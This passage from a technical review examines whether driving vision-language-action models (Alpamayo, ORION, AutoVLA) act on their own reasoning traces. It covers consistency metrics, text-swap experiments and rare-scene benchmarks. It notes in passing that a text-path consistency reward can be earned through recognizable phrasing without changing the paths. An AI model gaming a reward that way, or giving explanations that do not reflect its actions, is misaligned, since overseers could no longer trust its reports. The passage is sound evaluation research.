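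ORION and the Alpamayo models use different controllers, which may also contribute to the gap between them. If Alpamayo's target speed applies to the next control step, a tenth of a second ahead, a car at 3 m/s would have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to leave the 10 percent band, so ordinary braking would be counted as holding speed. The gap between ORION and Alpamayo is therefore weaker evidence than the gap between near and far for the same model.

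Alpamayo 1.5 received reinforcement learning intended to make its text match its path, but it does not clearly beat R1 here. It scores higher in 11 of the 20 cells where both have values, and lower in seven. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a consistency reward that is itself a matching rule. A program translates the path into basic motions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left," extracts a decision from the text, and gives a reward of 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. Text that the program can't interpret also gets 0, so a model can earn more reward by using recognizable phrases, even if its paths stay the same.

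### Following through on left and right

To test steering, Manalu and colleagues used the language model Qwen3.5-9B to label each trace as left, straight or right. They kept the scenes labeled left or right and checked which side the planned path ended on.

| Model | Scenes from | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6% |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2% |
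| Alpamayo 1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8% |
| Alpamayo R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8% |

ORION committed to a side too rarely to produce a result. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 38 to 54 percent for Alpamayo 1.5 and 40 to 58 percent for R1, so both are consistent with chance. On DriveLM, the median endpoints of AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths were 7.06 meters apart. The distance was 1 centimeter for Alpamayo 1.5 and 27 centimeters for R1. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the stated direction gives almost no information about which side the Alpamayo models' paths reach.

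That is true of the endpoints, but it does not show that the planned paths departed from the stated maneuvers. The traces that Manalu and colleagues print from Alpamayo 1.5 describe nudges, such as moving right to clear a stopped truck. *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge as a temporary offset, within the lane or briefly across its line, after which the car returns to its lane. A car that carried out the stated nudge exactly may therefore be back in the middle of its lane by the end of a 6.4-second path.

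The result then depends on how the road curves. Alpamayo's waypoints use the car's frame, in which "left" means left of the direction the car is facing at the start. On a bend of radius *R*, a car that follows its lane for a distance *L* ends up about *L*²/(2*R*) to the side. At 10 m/s, the path is 64 meters long. A bend with a radius of 500 meters moves its endpoint about 4.1 meters sideways. Even a 2-kilometer radius, which most drivers would call straight, moves it about 1 meter, which is more than the 0.8 meters that a car 1.9 meters wide can nudge from the center of a 3.5-meter lane before it crosses a line.

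*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives a real case from Alpamayo 1.5 in which a test based on the path's endpoint would wrongly find a contradiction. The trace called for a nudge to the left around a trash bin, but the lane curved right and the path ended 6.58 meters to the right. Relative to the lane center, the car moved from 0.96 meters on the right to 0.54 meters on the left, so it followed the instruction.

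Bends and nudges probably can't account for the whole result, however. A left turn at a junction should pass the endpoint test easily. If a fifth of the statements concerned such turns, the models carried them all out, and the paths matched the remaining statements half the time, follow-through would be 60 percent, which is outside both confidence intervals. Either the Alpamayo traces contained few junction turns or the models failed to make some of them. Manalu and colleagues don't break the statements down by maneuver, but they do show one case that road shape can't explain. After they erased a truck from the images, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left," but its path on the same road barely changed.

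*AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of rare driving scenes with written reasoning, checks its annotations with a different rule, based on heading. A path is a turn if the car's heading changes by more than 25 degrees, and straight otherwise. Over 64 meters, only a bend with a radius below about 147 meters would count as a turn. But the rule also classes nudges and most lane changes as straight, so it cannot check annotations of those maneuvers.

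### Measuring from the lane

Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of reasoning traces and planned paths from Alpamayo 1.5, generated in AlpaSim's reconstructions of real drives. People first judged whether each trace was grounded in the scene, safe to follow and coherent, and 100 traces passed. The path carried out the stated maneuver in 74 of those 100 cases and failed to in 26. One annotator did most of the labeling. In all ten pairs that a second annotator also labeled, the two agreed on whether the path matched the stated maneuver.

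The 74 percent covers speed as well as steering, and the team chose scenes for variety, so the figure isn't a corrected version of Manalu and colleagues' 45.8 percent. The 26 failures are the better evidence of reasoning-to-action errors, because a person had confirmed that each trace was sound and looked at the planned path on the road.

Yu and colleagues then tested three automatic methods against the human labels. The first follows *Alpamayo-R1*'s description of its consistency check and uses a dictionary of 200 phrases and thresholds for speed, acceleration and curvature. The second gives a judge model the trace and the raw waypoints. The third also gives the judge the car's position relative to its lane. To find the lane, a program lists the routes the map allows from the car's starting point and picks the one with the smallest sum of squared distances from the path. The ranges in the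 table cover four judge models.

| Method | Inconsistent pairs found, of 26 | Consistent pairs wrongly flagged, of 74 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Judge with raw waypoints | 18–22 | 15–28 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Judge with lane position | 21–23 | 4–22 | 0.65–0.82 |

Phrase matching flagged 22 pairs, so used alone it would give an alignment rate of 78 percent, close to the human figure of 74 percent. But it missed 17 of the 26 real failures and flagged 13 sound pairs, so a plausible overall rate does not prove that a matching rule works.

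The best judge, Claude Opus 5.5 with lane positions, found 21 failures and wrongly flagged four pairs. Some of the judges' remaining errors came from interpreting the text too literally. For example, the small model Qwen3.5-4B rejected a "stop" because the car was still moving at a few centimeters per second. The judges also had trouble with "keep distance" because their input included only the car's own motion, not the gap to the vehicle ahead. VLADriveBench avoids this problem by using the time to collision.

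### The Chain-of-Causation audit

In the workshop paper *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) ran Alpamayo R1 three times on each of 100 PhysicalAI-AV clips. They report that the mean consistency between text and path was 48.3 percent, and that the car continued in 37.9 percent of the cases where the text described a stop.

Their program finds the stated action by matching keywords, then applies a fixed test to the path. If the stated action is "stop," the speed at the end of the path must be below 0.5 m/s. If it is a turn, the path must move more than 1 meter sideways in the stated direction, so a car following a slight left bend would count as turning left.

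The stop test can fail a car that is doing what its text says. Suppose a car at 15 m/s has a red light far ahead, and its text reads "Stop for the red light." If it brakes comfortably at 2 m/s², it needs 7.5 seconds to stop, so at the end of the 6.4-second path it is still moving at 2.2 m/s, and the test records that it continued. VLADriveBench would count the same braking as agreement. Keywords can also cause errors, because "stopped truck" and "stop sign" both contain "stop" but are not instructions to stop. Mayumu and colleagues do not describe how their program handles such phrases or give the number of claimed stops behind the 37.9 percent.

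The mean consistency of 48.3 percent is lower than all four values the paper reports for individual actions: 62.1 percent for stopping, 69.0 percent for decelerating, and 100 percent each for keeping the lane and nudging. An average cannot be lower than every value that goes into it, so the mean must include other, lower scores. The program searches for ten kinds of action, and the other six may have scored badly. It may also give zero to text without a recognized action. The paper classes 53.3 percent of the 300 outputs, or about 160, as having low consistency but counts only 78 mismatches, so at least 82 outputs scored low without a recorded mismatch. Until someone explains those outputs, the mean should not be used to estimate how often R1's stated maneuver conflicts with its planned path.

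The perfect score for nudges is just as doubtful, because Manalu and colleagues tested the same model on the same collection of drives and found that its paths ended on the stated side about half the time. R1's path decoder outputs an acceleration for every tenth of a second, which doesn't fit Mayumu and colleagues' suggestion that it handles sideways movement naturally but has no explicit mechanism for committing to a speed.

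The audit's count of 94 scenes with missed pedestrians may also overstate the errors. The audit treats any pedestrian within 30 meters ahead of or behind the car and 15 meters to either side as relevant. It would count someone on the sidewalk behind the car as missed, although leaving that person out of a one-sentence trace is reasonable.

### Two responses to one image

Even a perfect measure of agreement between the text and the path would not show whether the text affected the path, because in AutoVLA, Alpamayo and ORION the image can also influence the path directly.

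At 2 to 4 m/s, ORION's text and path had the same main class in 1,538 of 1,653 cases, or 93 percent. Both were mostly classed as accelerating, so chance alone would produce about 74 percent agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.73. Text and path clearly vary together, but this doesn't show whether the text guided the path or both depended on the same image. Nguyen and colleagues favor the second explanation, based on experiments in which they replaced ORION's text.

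AutoVLA's high follow-through has a similar weakness. The model receives a driving instruction along with the images, and if that instruction names a turn, the model can repeat the turn in its text and plan the path directly from the instruction.

Changing the image also does not show whether the text affects the path. Mayumu and colleagues blurred R1's front-camera images and covered a tenth of their area. In 265 usable tests, text and path both changed in 83.4 percent, and only the path changed in 14.3 percent. Some of these changes may be chance, since R1's explanations also differed between runs on the unaltered images in 88 of the 100 clips. Even if the altered images caused every change, they could have affected the text and the path separately.

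Low agreement between the stated maneuver and the planned path doesn't prove that the text has no effect on the plan. Suppose a car moving at 3 m/s would have planned to reach 3.25 m/s, and the words "slow down" in its reasoning trace lower the target to 3.05 m/s. The text has influenced the plan, but VLADriveBench records a disagreement because the target is still above the current speed. To measure that influence, a tester has to change the words and keep the image the same.

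## Testing whether the reasoning changes the planned path

A text replacement test replaces the model's reasoning trace with other text, keeps all other inputs the same and measures how far the planned path moves. Nguyen and colleagues ran such tests on ORION and both Alpamayo models in CARLA. Manalu and colleagues used recorded drives to test the same three models and AutoVLA.

The tester has to replace the reasoning text at the point where it enters the planner. In AutoVLA, the new text replaces the old text that precedes the action tokens. Alpamayo's action expert reads stored values rather than words, so Nguyen and colleagues computed new values by running the language model over the new text one token at a time, as in ordinary generation. For ORION, they replaced the answers to its three questions before the model produced its planning token.

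### Ruling out other reasons for a change

A swap can move the path even if the meaning of the text has no influence on it, because the swap itself might disturb the computation, for instance by splitting the same words into different tokens. To check for this, a tester reinserts the model's own trace and confirms that the path doesn't change. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, reinsertion left Alpamayo's path exactly the same and moved ORION's by less than 2 millimeters at three seconds, probably because of rounding in the graphics processor. The path would also stay the same if the swapped text never reached the planner, so the tester also needs at least one replacement text that does move the path.

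Paths can also differ by chance, even between runs with identical images and text, because Alpamayo's action expert starts each path from random numbers. Fixing the random seed gives both runs the same starting numbers. One seed could give an unusual result, so both teams repeated their tests with several seeds.

A network may also react to any change in wording. Manalu and colleagues measured this by having the language model Llama-3.1-8B paraphrase each trace, and they subtracted the paraphrase's effect from the effect of each edit:

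Δ = *D*(*a*ₑ, *a*₀) − *D*(*a*ₚ, *a*₀).

Here *a*₀ is the path planned from the model's own trace, *a*ₑ is the path from the edited trace, and *a*ₚ is the path from the paraphrase. *D* is the ADE or FDE between two paths planned by the same model, so it measures how much the path changes rather than its error.

Finally, they blanked the camera images and measured how far each model's planned path moved. That distance serves as a scale for judging the effect of a text edit on the same model.

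Suppose the original trace in the pedestrian scene reads "A pedestrian is standing in the lane; stop." Changing it to "The lane is clear; keep speed" moves the path by an average of 0.90 meters. The paraphrase "Someone is standing in the lane, so come to a halt" moves it by 0.25 meters. The paired effect is the difference, 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 meters. If blanking the cameras moves the path by 3.25 meters, the paired effect is 20 percent of that distance. In a second scene, the edit might move the path by 0.20 meters and the paraphrase by 0.30, for a paired effect of −0.10 meters. The average paired effect over both scenes is 0.275 meters.

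Average displacement error (ADE) doesn't show the direction in which an edit to the reasoning changes the planned path. If the edited text reads "keep speed", the edit gets the same score whether the car brakes harder or brakes less, as long as the path changes by the same distance. Nguyen and colleagues instead measured the change in forward distance, which is negative when the planned path gets shorter.

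### ORION reacts to the words but not to their meaning

Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION on a city street and a suburban street, both without other road users. They wrote traces describing a pedestrian, an animal or a red light ahead, with an instruction to slow down and stop. They also used a trace that ORION had generated as the car braked. In that trace, the road is clear with a stationary car 30 meters ahead, and the recommendation is to keep speed.

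The table shows how each text changed the distance covered by the planned path after three seconds, averaged over nine seeds.

| Text given to ORION | City street | Suburban street |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane; stop | +0.19 m | +0.09 m |
| Red light; stop | +0.22 m | +0.13 m |
| Clear road; accelerate | +0.17 m | +0.12 m |
| ORION's own trace; keep speed | −0.43 m | −0.31 m |
| The same trace with its words shuffled | −0.42 m | −0.24 m |
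| "depicts" repeated to the same length | −0.82 m | −1.14 m |
| "depicts" three times in each answer | +0.23 m | +0.26 m |
| "depicts" 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m | −5.32 m |

The instructions to stop lengthened the planned path about as much as the instruction to accelerate did. On the city street, the car averaged more than 8 m/s with the "stop" texts, compared with 6.45 m/s with its own text.

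Shuffling the words of ORION's own trace hardly changed its effect on the city street, but the model could still have been picking up individual words such as "stationary," which survive shuffling. Repeating the word "depicts" to the same length had a larger effect than the original trace, even though the word carries no information about the road. The team chose "depicts" because it appeared in every trace on the route and seemed to have a strong influence. Changing ORION's general description of the scene often removed the braking effect, while changing its list of important objects or its driving instruction often made no difference.

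The number of words clearly affects the path. Three repetitions lengthened it and 150 shortened it by several meters, although the effect did not grow steadily in between. ORION does not normally generate anything like such long strings, so the 3.72 meters do not measure how much its text affects ordinary driving. The hand-written texts also differ in length, which makes the comparison between "stop" and "accelerate" less controlled. A better test would use opposite instructions with the same number of tokens.

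Based on these results, Nguyen and colleagues argue that ORION's text and path agree because both respond to the same images. So if ORION brakes and its trace mentions a red light, an engineer can't assume from the trace that the red light was the reason it braked.

### Alpamayo 1.5 slows down when the text calls for a stop

The same team gave Alpamayo single sentences in its usual style, again on empty roads, such as "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane." The first two columns show the change in the planned path after two seconds. The last column shows the change in distance actually driven after 5.9 seconds when the text was injected at every step, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses.

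| Text given to Alpamayo 1.5 | Planned, city | Planned, suburb | Driven, city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate; road clear | +0.083 m | +0.233 m | +0.2 m (−0.6 to 1.1) |
| Stop for the pedestrian | −0.346 m | −0.334 m | −14.9 m (−21.9 to −7.9) |
| Stop for the stationary car | −0.391 m | −0.328 m | −20.1 m (−23.0 to −17.1) |

Unlike ORION's path, Alpamayo 1.5's path got longer when the text called for acceleration and shorter when it called for a stop. Nguyen and colleagues did not use a paraphrase control here, but general sensitivity to unfamiliar wording would not explain why opposite instructions had opposite effects.

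The effect on a single plan is small. Losing 0.391 meters in two seconds corresponds to extra braking of

2 × 0.391 / 2² ≈ 0.2 m/s².

Braking comfortably at 2 m/s² would shorten the path by 4 meters, about ten times as much. So, on average, the sentence about the stationary car made the model plan to slow down slightly rather than stop.

The effect was much larger when the car drove. The car was 2.1 meters behind the run without injected text after two seconds, 10.2 meters behind after four seconds and 20.1 meters behind after 5.9 seconds. These distances correspond to steady extra braking of about 1.0 to 1.3 m/s². Each new plan starts from the lower speed left by the previous plans. The model also receives the car's recent motion, which now shows deceleration, and may continue that trend. A test of single plans can therefore understate the effect of a false statement that persists across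 traces. By the same reasoning, a false statement that appears in only one trace may have little effect.

The instruction to accelerate had no clear effect on the distance driven in the city, perhaps because the car was already near the simulation's top speed of 8.5 m/s. On the suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 had failed to finish the route while its traces mentioned nonexistent obstacles. When the instruction replaced the model's own reasoning text, the car finished in every trial, which suggests that the hallucinated obstacles in the text had helped to stop it. In tests with real obstacles, text that falsely described the road as clear led to crashes.

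Alpamayo R1 responded in the same directions but less strongly. Its two-second path changed by −0.043 meters with the pedestrian text, −0.066 meters with the car text and +0.051 meters with the accelerating text. Nguyen and colleagues describe R1's effects as three to five times weaker than those of Alpamayo 1.5. Compared with the city results above, however, the effect was about eight times weaker for the pedestrian text, about six times weaker for the car text and less than two times weaker for the accelerating text. The researchers attribute the difference between the models to reinforcement learning, but the two releases also differ in other ways.

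### Five edits to the models' own reasoning

Manalu and colleagues started from the traces that the models had generated for recorded scenes and edited them in five ways:

- **Deletion** removes the text.
- **Filler** replaces it with periods and line breaks of the same token length.
- **A swap** inserts the decision sentence from another scene.
- **A negation** uses a fixed template to reverse the decision. For example, it turns a stop for a pedestrian into a statement that the path is clear and the car should keep its speed.
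- **A rewrite** has Llama change the decision freely, for example from "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" to a nudge right around a truck on the left.

The first two edits test whether the planner needs meaningful text, and the other three test whether it responds to a different decision. Qwen3.5-9B labeled the original decisions, and the team used those labels to choose a different target decision for each scene.

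The table shows the average paired effects as ADE in meters. The percentages are relative to the effect of blanking the cameras, shown in the last row.

| Edit | AutoVLA, DriveLM | ORION, DriveLM | AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.450 (19%) | 0.178 (7%) | 0.667 (26%) | 0.219 (7%) | 0.005 (0%) |
| Filler | 0.393 (17%) | 0.194 (8%) | 0.440 (17%) | 0.027 (1%) | 0.098 (3%) |
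| Swap | 0.012 (1%) | 0.022 (1%) | 0.112 (4%) | 0.070 (2%) | 0.475 (14%) |
| Negation | 0.016 (1%) | 0.107 (4%) | 0.037 (1%) | 0.101 (3%) | 0.600 (18%) |
| Rewrite | 0.196 (8%) | −0.018 (−1%) | 0.261 (10%) | 0.483 (15%) | 0.639 (19%) |
| Cameras blanked | 2.37 | 2.41 | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

For Alpamayo 1.5, all three changes to the decision in the trace had a sizable effect. The rewrite had the largest, 0.639 meters, which Manalu and colleagues give as 19.46 percent of the camera-blanking effect. Deleting the text moved the path about as far as paraphrasing it did. The model can evidently plan nearly the same path without a trace, but a trace with a different decision changes the path. One explanation is that the original trace usually agrees with what the planner already gets from the images and the car's motion, so removing it takes away little information.

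AutoVLA shows the opposite pattern on both datasets. Its path moved most when the text was missing or meaningless, and the swaps and negations had little effect. The path usually ended on the side the trace named, but changing the stated decision often barely moved it. As with ORION, agreement between the trace and the path is weak evidence that the trace influenced the path.

AutoVLA may plan badly without its reasoning trace simply because the input format is unfamiliar, so the effect of deleting the trace doesn't show that the model uses the information in it. Replacing the trace with filler text has the same problem, although it does rule out a simple effect of text length.

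R1 responded strongly to the rewrites but only weakly to the swaps and negations. Some of this difference may come from the maneuvers involved, because the three edits can call for different maneuvers in the same scene, and a change from "stop" to "keep speed" should move a path much farther than a change from "nudge left" to "nudge right."

The models are also harder to compare because the three edits to the decision covered Alpamayo's whole sentence but only part of the longer traces. The edits changed the reason given for the action in AutoVLA's trace and the justification that follows the recommended action in ORION's, apparently leaving ORION's recommendation in place. ORION's planner might then have received the original recommendation with a contradictory reason. That would make the ORION result less convincing than the result of the repeated-word test, which replaced all three answers.

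### Why one team calls the influence strong and the other weak

Two teams tested the public version of Alpamayo 1.5 and got compatible measurements, but they describe their results differently. Nguyen and colleagues call the effect of the model's reasoning on its path strongly causal, whereas Manalu and colleagues describe the reasoning of the models they tested as weakly coupled to their driving.

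The two groups judge the size of the change differently. Nguyen and colleagues use Cohen's *d*, which divides the average change by its spread. For the stationary-car text on the city street, *d* is −1.04, which researchers usually consider a large effect. This means the change was consistent, but even a very small change can be consistent. For example, R1's path changed by less than 7 centimeters with the same text, yet its *d*, calculated from the average for each seed, is −1.08. Manalu and colleagues compare the change with the effect of removing the model's camera images, which makes almost any edit to one sentence look small.

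They also measure over different times. A steady change in braking has a much larger effect on position after 6.4 seconds, the length of Alpamayo's planned path, than after two. If the extra braking of 0.2 m/s² from the car text continued throughout the path, the endpoint would move by

½ × 0.2 × 6.4² ≈ 4 meters,

and the ADE would be about a third of that, or 1.3 meters. In Manalu and colleagues' test, the rewrite moved the endpoint by 2.09 meters and had an ADE of 0.639 meters. On this rough conversion, the text had about twice as much effect in CARLA as on recorded drives.

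Differences in the data could explain a factor of two. Nguyen and colleagues warn that CARLA's unfamiliar graphics probably weaken Alpamayo's visual signal and give the text more influence, so they treat their effect sizes as upper limits. The injected instructions to stop also called for a larger change than many of the edits to recorded scenes. Only Manalu and colleagues subtracted the effect of a paraphrase.

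It would be more useful to compare the shift in the path with the change that the new text calls for. In the earlier pedestrian example, the ADE between braking at 4 m/s² and keeping speed was 21.5 meters. If an edit changes "stop" to "keep speed" in that scene and the path moves by 0.64 meters, the planner has made only about 3 percent of the change. If the edit changes a nudge from left to right, a shift of 0.64 meters could be a large part of the maneuver. Averaging the two kinds of edit hides this difference. Neither study reports how often the new path matched the new instruction in these tests.

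### Conflicting instructions in a single scene

A smaller experiment found that the reasoning had no influence on the planned path. Chembu and colleagues replaced the reasoning traces of several models with texts that called for incompatible maneuvers. They also blocked selected inputs with attention masks, which stop one part of a network from receiving information from another. For example, if the text affects the path only when the images are hidden, the images normally override the text.

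OpenREAD planned the same path with every text as long as it could use the images. Alpamayo 1.5 did so no matter which inputs Chembu and colleagues masked. They conclude that the reasoning did not determine the path in this scene.

The test covered only one scene, and its result is presented as proof that such cases exist. It doesn't contradict the two larger studies, since the text can have a clear effect on average and none in a particular scene. When the path doesn't change at all, the tester also needs the extra check described earlier, which is to see whether some other text, substituted in the same way, changes Alpamayo 1.5's path. Without that check, the tester can't tell whether the planner ignored the replacement text or never received it.

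### Training models with and without reasoning

Researchers can also train several versions of a model, each without one kind of information. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built the DriveMind dataset from the recorded drives in nuPlan. GPT-4.1 used the recorded objects, traffic lights and lanes to write a reasoning trace for each scene. The models received images and text describing the car's current motion, past path and route instruction.

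The table gives nuPlan scores, out of 100, for three-second plans. In the closed-loop tests, the other road users did not react to the car.

| Training and input | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images, and motion and route text | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Without reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
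| With reasoning and images, but without motion and route text | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, made almost no difference to the scores, but removing the text about motion and route made the plans much worse. Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning–Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that training produces reasoning as a byproduct and that the plan does not depend on it. After reinforcement learning that rewarded good plans, the model that produces reasoning scored slightly lower, at 92.25 and 91.74.

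The model without images scored almost 93, so most of the test scenes must be easy to handle by continuing the car's recent motion. That leaves little room for good reasoning to improve the score, which limits what this experiment can show about reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* did report better paths on difficult scenes after training on reasoning traces.

Manalu and colleagues raise a different objection. Comparing a model trained with reasoning traces to one trained without them shows whether learning to write reasoning improves planning, but not whether a particular trained model uses its reasoning. The first model might rely on its traces even if the second reaches the same score in another way. Testing this requires changing the reasoning text while keeping the model fixed.

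A revised version of Song and colleagues' paper adds such a test, so the objection applies only to the earlier versions. When they replaced the reasoning-trained model's stated decision, its open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39 and its closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. This supports the hypothesis for this model, but the scores measure the quality of the plan rather than how far the path moved. The test could miss changes too small to affect the scores, such as the shifts of about half a meter that Manalu and colleagues found for Alpamayo 1.5.

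Song and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the final layer, 27.0 percent of the attention from the planned-path tokens went to the motion and route text, 19.4 percent to the reasoning and 1.8 percent to the images. The team concludes that the model plans almost exclusively from the motion and route text. The measurements don't support so strong a conclusion, because the reasoning received a substantial share in the final layer and more attention than the motion and route text in the shallow and middle layers they measured. Attention also doesn't show how much the path would change if the reasoning were different.

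Their most direct evidence comes from a test that added a false sideways speed, equal to 10 percent of the car's forward speed, to the motion text and left the images unchanged. The end of the planned path moved by 5.89 meters on average, a little more than twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. GPT-4o, which had no driving-specific training in this test, overreacted less. The end of its path moved by 2.55 meters, about 1.35 times the expected distance.

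In another test, the team mirrored the sideways part of the car's past path, so that a history of moving left became one of moving right. They left the current motion and the images unchanged. In every sample they inspected, the model trained with reasoning and reinforcement learning still gave correct reasons for steering left, but then planned a path to the right. The mirrored history caused this reasoning-to-action error, since no other input had changed.

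## Estimating how often the errors occur in rare situations

An error rate measured on a set of test scenes applies only to scenes like those. To estimate how often a car would make the error on the road, a tester also has to know how often such scenes occur:

errors per kilometer = situations per kilometer × errors per situation.

The table works this out for a hypothetical model. All of the numbers are invented.

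| | Pedestrian standing in the lane | Junction without a traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| How often the car meets the situation | once per 50,000 km | twice per km |
| Error | plans a path through the pedestrian | invents a red light |
| Share of situations with the error | 20% | 0.01% |
| Errors per distance | one per 250,000 km | one per 5,000 km |

The model is 2,000 times as likely to plan a path through a pedestrian it encounters as to hallucinate a red light at a junction. But it encounters so many more junctions that it hallucinates 50 red lights for every path it plans through a pedestrian. The pedestrian error is probably still more dangerous, so a single total of errors per kilometer would be misleading.

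### What a test without failures can establish

If a model fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no failures in 300 trials, the true rate could still be about 1 percent. For very small *n*, the tester needs the exact formula, which gives an upper bound of 78 percent after two trials without a failure.

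Suppose the hypothetical car drives 100,000 kilometers and never plans a path through a pedestrian. It will have met only about two pedestrians standing in its lane, so the drive provides almost no evidence about how the model handles them. The upper bound on the error rate per kilometer is three per 100,000 kilometers, or about one per 33,000. The car would need to drive 750,000 kilometers without an error to show that the rate is below one per 250,000.

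Testing on constructed scenes requires far less driving. If the model passes 300 of them and the car meets a pedestrian once per 50,000 kilometers, the upper bound on the error rate is one per 5 million kilometers. Establishing the same bound by driving would take 15 million kilometers without an error. But this method assumes that the constructed scenes resemble the real ones and that the tester knows how often the real ones occur. If the tester estimates that frequency from two pedestrian encounters in 100,000 kilometers, the 95 percent interval runs from about one encounter per 14,000 kilometers to one per 410,000.

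The trials must also be independent. Three runs of the same scene with different random seeds are likely to fail together, so 300 runs spread over 100 scenes may support a bound closer to 3 percent than to 1 percent.

### Pairing each rare scene with an ordinary one

A model that fails in a rare scene might have failed at the same place without the rare event. To find out how many failures the event adds, a tester needs an otherwise identical scene without it.

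*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) has 100 such pairs, built in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same roads, traffic and destination. One contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other changes it in one of 17 ways, for example by replacing a crossing pedestrian with an animal. The models drive each route in closed loop, with three random seeds.

The table gives the share of routes completed successfully by four of the seven learned models and by a rule-based driver. SimLingo, like ORION, is a driving model built on a language model. PlanT 2.0 and the rule-based driver get the objects' true positions from the simulator.

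| Model | Ordinary routes | Changed routes | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
| Rule-based driver | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 | 1.8% |

ORION failed on 54 percent of the changed routes and 48 percent of the ordinary ones. A tester who ran only the changed routes might have blamed all of its failures on the rare situations. The rule-based driver's results show that nearly all of the changed routes can be driven successfully.

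The seven learned models' scores drop by an average of 22.8 percent in relative terms, or 15.0 percentage points. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving VLAs that describes the benchmark, explains that the relative drop is the difference between the two scores divided by the ordinary score.

The average also depends on which situations the benchmark includes. For the four models with the best scores in ordinary situations, a combined measure of driving quality and success fell by 7.2 percent when they had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. It fell by 53.6 percent when the situation required an unfamiliar behavior, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. PlanT 2.0's score fell by 69.5 percent on blocked roads even though it was given the obstacles' positions, so poor vision can't explain the drop.

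In one of these situations, a group of pedestrians walks along the car's lane. SimLingo collided in 87 percent of cases, and its text often described following a car or cyclist that wasn't there. That rate would fit 13 collisions in 15 runs, and five routes with three seeds each would give 15 runs. Even if those runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 62 to 96 percent.

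### ReactBench-AD: hazards inserted into real recordings

CARLA's graphics put models trained on real images at a disadvantage. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, avoided this by adding objects to real recordings:

1. They found the point that the recorded car's front bumper reached 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds later. These are the benchmark's four look-ahead times.
2. At that point they placed a standing pedestrian, a stationary car, or a pedestrian who walks across the road at 1.4 meters per second and gets there at the same moment as the car.
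3. They rendered the object into the camera views and earlier frames that should show it, and changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow.
4. Each model planned one path from the original images and one from the edited images, using the same random seed.

The benchmark has 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM and 1,045 from PhysicalAI-AV, with the car traveling at 5 to 40 km/h. Each scene has 12 edited versions, one for each combination of three objects and four look-ahead times.

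The team tested four VLAs: AutoVLA, ReCogDrive, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 (the "2 Super" release). They also tested two world-action models, DriveWAM and SimWAM, which build on a video generator instead of a language model. All six models planned paths for the NAVSIM scenes, but only the Alpamayo models did so for PhysicalAI-AV. On NAVSIM, the Alpamayo models had fewer cameras than usual and a longer gap between frames, so the PhysicalAI-AV results are the fairer test of them.

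The main measure is the share of safe plans, *P*. On NAVSIM, a plan is safe if the car causes no collision and stays on the drivable area during the first four seconds. PhysicalAI-AV has no suitable maps, so there only collisions count. The safety change is

Δ*P* = *P*(plan from the edited images) − *P*(plan from the original images),

with both plans scored in the scene that contains the object. The plan from the original images shows what would have happened if the model had ignored the object.

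A second measure, the trajectory invariance rate, is the share of scenes in which the average displacement error (ADE) between the two plans is below a chosen threshold. It shows how often the plan barely changed, whether or not it was safe.

The table gives the percentage of safe plans at a look-ahead time of 2.0 seconds, first for the original images and then for the edited ones. The difference is Δ*P*.

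| Model and scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 2.7 → 37.8 | 2.3 → 38.0 | 1.7 → 27.4 |
| Alpamayo 2, PhysicalAI-AV | 2.1 → 36.2 | 2.2 → 18.1 | 2.0 → 27.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | 5.9 → 14.6 | 5.1 → 22.7 | 3.7 → 32.5 |
| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | 10.5 → 18.9 | 11.2 → 23.5 | 10.2 → 32.6 |
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | 0.3 → 1.2 | 0.3 → 1.3 | 0.5 → 3.8 |
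| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 2.0 |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | 0.2 → 0.3 | 0.2 → 2.2 | 0.2 → 5.8 |
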